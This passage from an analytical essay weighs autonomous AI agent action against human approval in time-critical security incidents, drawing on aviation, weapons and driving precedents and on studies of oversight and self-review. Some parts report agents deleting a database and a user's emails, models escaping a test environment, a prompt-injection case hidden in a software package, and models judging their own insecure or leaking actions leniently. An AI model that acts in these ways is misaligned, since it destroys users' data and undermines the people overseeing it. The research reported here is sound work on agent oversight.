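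Other critics doubt that speed is the main problem. The NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the current attack tools are noisy and easy to detect. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told Zurier that defensive AI cannot make up for a "broken foundation". Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing everything an attacker could reach that staff don't need. A company that has already deleted the forgotten key doesn't need an agent to respond when someone finds it. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio warned in SecurityWeek that old systems and slow patching will keep most organisations well below machine speed.

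This reply may weaken as attackers' models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December 2026 two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the test contained no planted flaw. In response, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. A company that patches within hours has less time to test each patch, and a bad patch is one of the mistakes Chismon warned about. So even basic precautions can force a company to choose between acting fast and waiting for a person to check.

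### Older machines that act without waiting

Engineers have for decades built machines that act faster than people, and supporters of machine speed can cite at least one success, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Before 2014, flying into the ground caused about three quarters of pilot deaths in the Air Force's F-16 fighters. The aircraft already had warning systems, but a warning doesn't help a pilot who has passed out or is looking the wrong way. The Air Force therefore installed Auto GCAS, which can take control of the aircraft.

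Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and calculates how much room the aircraft would need to pull up. When any further delay would leave too little room, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time with a switch on the control stick.

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived towards the ground. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio to recover, but the student couldn't hear. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving about a dozen pilots.

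Auto GCAS's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not impede" the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. It therefore waits until the last moment at which recovery is still possible, when an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. In the earlier notation, it follows H(T)A, with T set to that moment. Auto GCAS can calculate T from the aircraft's speed and the height of the ground, whereas Electric Elves had to estimate a sensible T for each meeting.

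The collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, is a more complicated case. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the main phone lines and part of the radar system. The controller noticed the danger with less than a minute left and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

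The two TCAS units had coordinated their advice, and the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction alone would probably have worked too, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. German investigators found that the rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller disagrees.

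Überlingen is therefore good evidence for deciding in advance whose judgement takes priority, but weaker evidence for removing people, because TCAS only advised the pilots, who flew the aircraft. A company whose agent disconnects a server at 3:02 needs a similar rule for an engineer who wakes at 3:10, sees that customers are offline and wants to reconnect it. Aviation could give TCAS priority because it has more information than a controller in the last few seconds. An engineer may know about the new backup service when the agent has no information about it, so this company might sensibly give the engineer priority.

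The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is the worst precedent for advocates of this view. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery's software misidentified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery did not receive the jet's identification signal, and it lacked links to other units that might have corrected the mistake. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

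Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. In April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), commanders had ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

The Patriots also engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so switching them off would have had victims too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots operated too automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 missions, which gave the Patriots millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. A network agent has the same problem. If it examines five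 million harmless connections a day and mistakes one in a million for theft, it will disconnect five of them every day.

The evidence from the two shootdowns is mixed. The person who approved the shot at the Tornado had a minute to think and little information beyond what the machine provided, and the approval step didn't save the crew. A pause for approval might have saved the Hornet's pilot.

### The Pentagon's exemption for fast attacks

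US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean approving each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

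The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the reviews, including those that protect occupied places or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These attacks come too fast, or in numbers too large, for people to handle one by one. Guns that defend ships against missiles are the standard example. The exempt weapons may target objects but not people. Operators must supervise them and be able to stop them before they do unacceptable damage.

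The original 2012 version called these weapons "human-supervised". The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, changed the term to "operator-supervised" and extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 still cited the 2023 version.

This is probably the closest that any major policy comes to endorsing machine speed, but it grants only bounded authority with a human on the loop. People limit the targets, place and purpose in advance. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it neither permits nor forbids an agent to defend a military network alone. The supervision it requires may have little effect in a real attack if the weapon fires before its operator has understood what it is firing at.

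### How much carries over to AI agents

Auto GCAS has one task, and the danger it deals with is stationary, follows known physics and involves no deception. Engineers could flight-test the system for years before pilots relied on it, and a needless activation usually takes control from the pilot for a few seconds. An agent that runs on a language model may have to deal with thefts, faulty updates and forgotten backup services in the same week. It can't calculate the last safe moment to act, because that depends on unknowns such as which records a thief wants and how fast the next copy will run.

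In this respect the agent's problem is much more like the Patriot's. The Patriot's computers could predict a missile's flight well enough, but they misidentified the object. Identifying what is happening is also the hard part when a server starts sending data to a new address. A network agent has the added difficulty that an attacker can study its responses and stage a false emergency. The Patriot's record suggests that a narrow task and good flight predictions don't make automatic action safe if the machine can badly misidentify its target.

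Agents are also harder to test. To be 95% confident that an agent wrongly shuts down a system in fewer than one incident in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 test incidents with no wrong shutdowns (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The test incidents would have to resemble real ones, and the results could go out of date quickly because attackers change their methods, companies change their networks, and developers replace the model every few months.

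Supporters of machine speed have some good replies. They can run thousands of simulated attacks overnight, which nobody could do with test flights. They can also say that the engineer would really be asleep, so an agent that is right 80% of the time could be far better than no response, even if it is a poor substitute for the well-informed engineer critics compare it with. An agent's flexibility is also an advantage, because an attacker can learn a fixed rule and avoid triggering it. For example, an intruder who knows the company blocks large transfers can send many small ones, a pattern that a language model might detect.

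These replies justify some action at machine speed, but they don't show which action. If slowing a server's traffic would contain most of the damage, the speed of the attack is no reason for the company to allow anything more drastic.

Advocates can answer that small measures sometimes fail. If ransomware is spreading through a hospital, slowing the network may only delay the loss of every system, while disconnecting everything could leave doctors without patient records. But the hospital's managers could decide this beforehand as well. After checking that a ward can work on paper for a day, they could authorise the agent to cut off the ward's computers once ten of them start encrypting files. The action would be drastic, but a person who knew the hospital would have accepted the consequences.

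The older machines offer little support for the machine-speed view in emergencies that nobody has written a rule for, because none of them improvises. Auto GCAS, for example, has never had to invent a manoeuvre. The most interesting promise of the view is that a language-model agent might find a way to save the hospital that its managers hadn't thought of. To do so, it would need the same kind of ability that OpenAI's models used to get out of their test and into Hugging Face.

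## Can a person judge well in the time available?

A person who has to approve an agent's actions can fail by answering too late, as the engineer might at 3 a.m., or by answering in time without really looking at the request. More time would help the engineer, but it does little for someone who clicks "approve" out of habit. Supporters of machine speed mostly talk about lateness, but the most striking recent evidence is about inattention, and it casts doubt on approval as a safeguard.

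### Approving without looking

The evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study comparing auto mode with human testers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they approved or refused commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

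The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
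| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added little to auto mode's automatic check. Testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so adding their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but people and the check seem to find the same commands difficult.

Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore explains part of the problem, but shorter shifts and fewer prompts would help only a little, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

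The study has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so an engineer protecting customer records would probably be more careful, though people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether a few people are reliably good at catching them, or whether people pay more attention after a near miss. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, and Anthropic makes the check that performed so much better. Still, the gap is very large. Even if real engineers were three times as attentive as these testers, they would catch only about 41% of dangerous commands.

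Willison accepts that people stop reading prompts when they see too many, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about instructions that attackers hide in material the agent reads. In his example, a software package tells the agent to download some "model files" before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. A user could read that request carefully and still approve it, because the text of the command doesn't reveal the theft.

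Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions points the same way but is weaker evidence. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, where 7 was the score for deleting rows from a live database. There was a gap at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

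Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and looking only at flagged sessions can also skew the comparison. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 sessions do serious harm in either mode, and the safety systems flag all of them. If more false alarms in auto mode bring the number flagged to 417, against 159 with manual approval, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval, even though auto mode has prevented no harm. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the reported gap arose this way.

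"Manual approval" may also involve less approving than the name suggests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Ghanem predicted that organisations would stop requiring approvals that had become a formality, and many individual users have already done so.

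### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. By itself, this is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is a better clue to whether they read before deciding.

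Part of the difference is that a plan contains more to disagree with, and someone who rejects a plan often just wants it changed, though they have to read it to know that. Users can also judge a plan by what they want done, which they understand better than anyone else, but they may have no idea whether a single command is safe on a particular system.

This suggests that people should spend their attention on the aims and limits of a task and leave most individual commands to an automatic check. Something still has to block actions that go beyond an approved plan, though. PocketOS's agent set out to fix a credential mismatch, and a plan for that would probably not have mentioned deleting the database.

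This supports bounded authority in emergencies. The company with the leaking server can review its plan for a data theft during working hours, when its engineers can argue about which customers would lose service. The ICRC's objection still applies, because the facts may have changed by the night of the theft. But the engineer who is woken that night has to answer only one question, such as whether anyone has set up a new backup service, instead of reading thirty commands.

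Agents could also ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a user would see about one request for every 125 actions. This would be a big improvement, but it depends on software recognising which actions are irreversible, and the 0.8% is itself Claude's estimate. Testers who had seen only a few prompts still missed most of the dangerous commands, so a rare prompt also needs to look different from an ordinary one and state plainly what the user would lose.

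### From approving to watching

In the February study, people could choose how to supervise Claude Code. Experienced users let it act without manual approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more.

Experienced users may trust the agent too much. They have had hundreds of sessions without a disaster, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If one session in 1,000 destroyed something important, a user would still have a 47% chance of completing 750 sessions without such a loss (0.999^750 ≈ 0.47). People also seem to be less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, such as searching software for unknown security flaws. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

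Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. They watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, which the company thinks matters more than approving each action. It advises governments not to require such approvals, because they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the agent, but its later experiment gives the advice some support. If people catch only one in seven dangerous commands when asked for approval, removing the approval prompts would sacrifice little protection.

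The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching closely. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt it. Once they turn approvals off, interrupting is the only way to object, so the rate would go up even if they had become slightly less attentive. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings pushed new users towards approval.

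Users interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the agents that were "doing too much" may have been about to break something, but most of the interruptions look like ordinary steering. Settling the question would require knowing how many dangerous actions people stopped or missed, which the study didn't measure.

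Each reading is probably true of some people. Watching seems reasonable for software that users can test and restore. In an emergency, it helps only if the person watching can take control quickly and use it well, and most of the research on that is about cars.

### How long drivers take to regain control

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film but require the driver to take over in situations the car can't handle. Researchers have studied this handover in simulators for more than a decade. An early study, *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014), compared returning control at regular intervals with returning it based on how long the driver had been looking away from the road.

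Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake at least a tenth of the way. In one large analysis they reviewed, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly and a few take far longer, so a system designed for the average driver would leave the slow ones in danger.

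Drivers also make their first input well before they have proper control. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) combined data from two simulator experiments and found that drivers took eight to ten seconds to settle into steady steering and speed. Heart rate and skin conductance, both signs of stress, took longer to return to normal. In the studies Gruden and colleagues reviewed, cars typically gave about six seconds' warning, so a typical driver would reach the obstacle before their steering and speed had settled.

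Other experiments that Gruden and colleagues review found slower recoveries. When researchers asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, drivers took an average of 11.5 to 28.7 seconds, depending on the experiment. In another study, for more than five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers spent over ten seconds of every minute outside their lane.

People act sooner when they are hurried, but they don't act better. Drivers given three seconds' warning reacted soonest, while those given seven reacted most safely. Some warning designs sped up drivers' reactions but led to worse manoeuvres, and in an earlier study some drivers braked and then did nothing else to avoid the collision. An engineer who disconnects a server within a minute of waking may be reacting in much the same way.

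All of these drivers were allowed to stop watching the road. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied drivers who were supposed to supervise, as humans on the loop, while their ordinary cars steered and controlled their own speed. They used recordings of 364 drivers on real roads to review 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In about two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

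Even so, the danger usually grew before it shrank. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the one in front if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the driver's car was still closing on another when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, on average.

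This shows that harm continues to build up while a person is taking control, even when that person is alert and has already started to act. It doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse, since they often took over because the gap was closing, and a car can't slow down instantly. Similarly, Summer Yue's agent went on deleting emails from her inbox while she ran to the computer.

Liang and colleagues suggest warning drivers early enough to cover their expected takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended warnings left a further 6 seconds, so most of the warning time was for what happens after the first response. Seven seconds is common in experiments but may be too short for many drivers, and recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers can mistake a warning that comes too early for a false alarm and ignore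 it.

These times are much too short for an engineer, who has to log in and work out what is happening, whereas a driver only has to look up. Engineers probably also respond before they are in control, and the gap may well be larger for them. If an engineer acknowledges the alarm at 3:02 and types the first command at 3:06, the company's records will show a fast response, even though the engineer might not understand what the server is doing until 3:30.

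### A warning that nobody has to answer

Regulators have already decided how long an automated car should wait for its driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. When such a system needs the driver, it issues a warning and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, it starts stopping the car, but no earlier than ten seconds after the warning began. It may do so sooner if the car or the system has a severe failure.

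This is H(T)A in the notation Scerri and colleagues used for Electric Elves, with T at least ten seconds and A limited to one cautious action. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Most drivers can respond in that time, but the slowest in the research could not, and many who do respond in time will still be unsteady.

The regulation doesn't rely on the driver to respond. If the system knows in advance that it will have to hand over control, for example because the motorway ends, it must warn the driver early enough that it can still stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. If a collision is imminent, the system brakes or swerves by itself.

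A company could plan its escalations the same way, with the agent raising the alarm early enough that the fail-safe default still works if everyone sleeps through it. But most companies have no default as safe as stopping a car, and even a car that stops on a motorway can cause an accident. Disconnecting the server takes customers offline. Slowing its traffic is probably the nearest equivalent to stopping a car, but somebody still has to deal with the thief.

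The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. It looks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have appeared in the last 30 seconds. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt, the warning starts immediately. An agent guarding a network could check whether the engineer's phone is reachable, though not whether the engineer is awake, and call the second engineer immediately if the phone is unreachable.

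### Testing whether oversight is real

A company that relies on approvals can find out whether they work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft that proposes a common way to describe agents at banks, judges an agent's autonomy by what its supervisors do. If a bank says that a person approves every important action, its records have to show people taking time over requests, editing some and rejecting others. If they accept everything by reflex, the draft assigns the agent a higher autonomy level, regardless of its settings. A coding agent whose users behaved like Anthropic's testers would very likely be assigned a higher level.

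Approval times and rejection rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A reviewer who approves a long command in one second hasn't read it, but one who takes five minutes may have been away from the screen. A low rejection rate could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is good.

Planted errors avoid this problem. The bank occasionally inserts a request that is wrong in some important way, blocks it from taking effect, and records whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person, and a company could do it throughout the year with its own staff and systems. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 90% of such errors, the company would need to see the reviewer catch 29 in a row (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If it planted one in every 100 requests, that would take 2,900 requests. The planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the agent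 really makes, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. If reviewers read more carefully because any request might be a test, that is an added benefit.

For an agent that works alone and calls for help, Hsu and colleagues would test the handover itself. They would measure whether the agent asks at the right moments, and how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and to reach competent control. They would also record what information the person receives and what the agent does in the meantime.

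For the server, this means a drill on a night the engineer doesn't expect. The company stages a harmless transfer that looks like theft and lets the alarm go off. It records when the engineer answers and when they can correctly say where the data is going and what disconnecting the server would break. A few drills a year can't establish a precise average, but if the engineer needs 47 minutes and the records would be gone in 20, one drill could be enough to show that the plan doesn't work.

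The company would then have to pay for a night shift, slow the possible theft or give the agent more authority. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that acts without approval but can fall back on a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person. That is a good argument for letting the agent act without approval if the company has tested the safe state as thoroughly as it tested the engineer.

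## Can a hurried agent catch its own mistakes?

When an agent acts before anyone can respond, only the agent can catch its mistakes in time. It can check its work in several ways, but every check uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### What each check costs in time

The agent guarding the server at 3 a.m. has six main ways to check its belief that the transfer is theft:

| Check | What happens | Time it takes |
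|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent gives the probability that it is right | A second or so |
| Rereading | The agent reviews its reasoning in the same conversation | One more response |
| Fresh copy | The same model reviews the case in a new conversation | Longer, because the copy has to read the evidence again |
| Another model | A different model reviews the case | Similar to a fresh copy, depending on the model's speed |
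| Outside test | The agent gets a new fact, such as who owns the address receiving the data | As long as the test takes |
| Asking | A person or a stronger model decides | Ten minutes on average for the engineer |

Researchers rarely publish how long these checks take, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports how many steps they took when fresh copies of a model reviewed code changes. An ordinary review took 12.7 steps on average, and a review in which the copy was told to look for bugs took 23.4. In a test in *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 19 seconds to respond. If each review step took that long, the ordinary review would last about four minutes and the search for bugs about seven and a half.

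In the earlier calculation, a four-minute delay loses 4 points and a delay of seven and a half minutes loses about 14, so the bug hunt would have to improve the decision by more than 14 points to justify the longer delay. But the agent can also run a review while it waits for the engineer. If it was going to wait seven minutes anyway, the ordinary review adds no delay.

### Rereading an answer

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and got more mixed results.

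Rereading helped most when the model could easily check its answer. One set of logic puzzles is hard to solve, but checking a solution only requires seeing whether each condition holds. Rereading removed about two thirds of the errors on these puzzles, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so it would have scored slightly higher without rereading. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one percentage point on expert-level exam questions, correcting 10.6% of its answers and changing 9.3% from right to wrong.

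The strongest models generally gained least, perhaps because they already check their answers while reasoning. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests a more worrying explanation, that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. It found that two weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did, but the comparison included GPT-3.5, which is too old to tell us much about current agents.

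Better models will probably be better at rereading their own work, but rereading can't supply a missing fact. An agent working at 3 a.m. can check that its command names the right server, but it can't learn from rereading the same logs whether an employee set up a backup service on Friday. A test outside the logs might settle that in seconds.

### Leniency towards its own work

Rereading has another weakness. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge an action more leniently when the conversation makes it look like their own. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks:

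- Models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how correct the fixes were. The software's own tests showed which ones worked.
- The researchers planted comments in code that told models to write something insecure. They kept the cases where the model obeyed, then asked it to rate the danger or decide whether to approve the change.
- Models rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared computer-use scenarios. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest included malware pop-ups and legitimate notifications.
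- An email agent that faced replacement could leak confidential documents to outsiders. Models rated the risk of what it did.

The researchers presented the actions in three ways. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the second, it appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

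In the baseline, models rated a working bug fix higher than a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix was in the model's previous reply and 89% when the model wrote and rated it together, mostly because models rated broken fixes higher. In one of the tests with planted comments, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change when it appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

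Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect. In new conversations, the researchers told the model that it had written an insecure change, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the change was in the model's own reply, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the change. It often vanished when the researchers put another model's code in the same position.

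Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own output and that having produced it acts as a commitment, but they haven't identified the mechanism. A plausible explanation is that developers train models to behave consistently within a conversation. An earlier reply gives the model something to be consistent with, unlike a sentence about who wrote the text.

Designers should copy the action and the evidence into a new conversation as a user's material. Asking the model to be objective, or saying that somebody else wrote the code, is no substitute. The new conversation takes longer because the model has to process the evidence again. Developers should also test a reviewer on actions it produced itself. Testing it on another model's code would have given 99% in all three versions and hidden the problem. Claude Code's auto mode already uses a separate classifier for the review.

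These tasks were short and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The bias did not appear for every model on every task, and nobody has measured it in the long sessions in which agents usually work.

### Overconfidence in fresh copies

A new conversation removes the leniency but not the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues used fresh copies throughout, on 100 harder coding tasks whose solutions averaged 107 lines across four files. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2-Codex rated a working solution above a broken one only 58% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. All three models also expected far more success than they had:

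| Model | Tasks solved | Success predicted by ordinary review | Success predicted by bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The bug hunt made predictions more realistic, but it lowered GPT's confidence equally for good and bad solutions, so GPT got no better at telling them apart. The bug hunt seemed to help the other two models tell them apart, though with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

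Asking Claude for predictions during the work was no more useful. Its confidence fell in 97% of runs, by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. A company that used falling confidence as an alarm would therefore get an alarm in almost every run.

Using several models, as the six cyber agencies recommend for high-stakes actions, may not help much either. The three models agreed on 87% of tasks when Kaddour and colleagues asked them to predict the outcome before any work began, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. When the models had to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. A company that uses several models as reviewers should ask them for reasons to refuse, and alert a person when they disagree.

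Later studies found the same tendency. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in physical settings. The models started out expecting almost complete success, and their estimates became more accurate as they worked but were still too high at the end. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict errors better than the step number alone.

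Lin and colleagues also point out that accurate confidence in each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, is 90% sure of each, and gets each right 90% of the time. If all its errors fall in the same runs, 90% of runs have no errors. If the errors are independent, about 35% of runs have none. If no two errors fall in the same run, every run contains one, so the agent never finishes the task correctly even though its confidence in each step is accurate.

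### Thinking while the world keeps moving

Most tests of agents pause while the agent thinks, so they don't show what is lost when it takes time to check its work. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that keep running while the agent thinks. The agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards apples that soon disappear, or cooks alongside a partner.

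The gym measures time in tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one after another. This makes results comparable across computers of different speeds. The game advances one step whenever the agent has had time to produce a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent hasn't chosen a move by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

The study compared three designs. The fast agent, which used the model DeepSeek-V3, chose a move at every step with little reasoning. The planner, which used DeepSeek-R1, reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out a sequence of moves, even if the game had changed in the meantime. AgileThinker ran both models in parallel. Its planner reasoned continuously, and towards the end of each step its fast model used the current state of the game and the planner's unfinished reasoning to choose a move.

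The average scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best possible, were:

| Tokens per step | Approximate time | Fast agent | Planner | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The times are based on the 0.047 seconds per token that Wen and colleagues measured. The planner was nearly useless with six minutes per move because the game had changed by the time it had a plan. Cutting its reasoning short made it perform even worse. DeepSeek-R1 usually hadn't reached a decision when the researchers stopped it after 4,000 tokens, and it scored about 0.01.

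AgileThinker was not always the best choice. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games with 4,000 tokens per step, the fast agent alone averaged 0.42 and AgileThinker 0.39. If the planner has too little time to produce anything useful, reading its unfinished reasoning can distract the fast agent.

These models are more than a year old. Current ones are much more capable but have the same problem. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. With the clock running, the best model succeeded 44% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 70% of tasks when the clock stopped while it thought, and on 14% when the clock kept running. More reasoning helped all six models tested with a paused clock, but with the clock running, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8%.

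In one board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, kept rechecking the coordinates, and answered after 12.5 seconds. A check meant to prevent a mistake caused the agent to miss its turn. Tang and colleagues attribute 19% of 2,326 failed runs to reasoning that didn't fit the time available.

Twenty-seven people also attempted the tasks. They succeeded in 72% of attempts at the games, compared with 32% for the best agent, but in only 7% of attempts at the web tasks, compared with the agent's 52%. The web tasks required reading unfamiliar instructions quickly, which is closer to an agent's job at 3 a.m. than steering a snake is, so the results mildly favour the agent. But an on-call engineer would know the company's network much better than these people knew the websites.

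Speed alone isn't enough either. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of six games when the games paused while it decided. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.5 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.5. No model averaged more than 17.

The researchers then used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote short instructions for Jev. The researchers adopted new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev's score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from the teacher during play. This is still a poor score, but the method suits a company with a server to guard. A slow, capable model could study staged thefts during the day and write rules for a faster one to apply at night.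 Engineers could read the rules first, so the faster model would be much closer to having bounded authority than to improvising.

### Knowing when to ask

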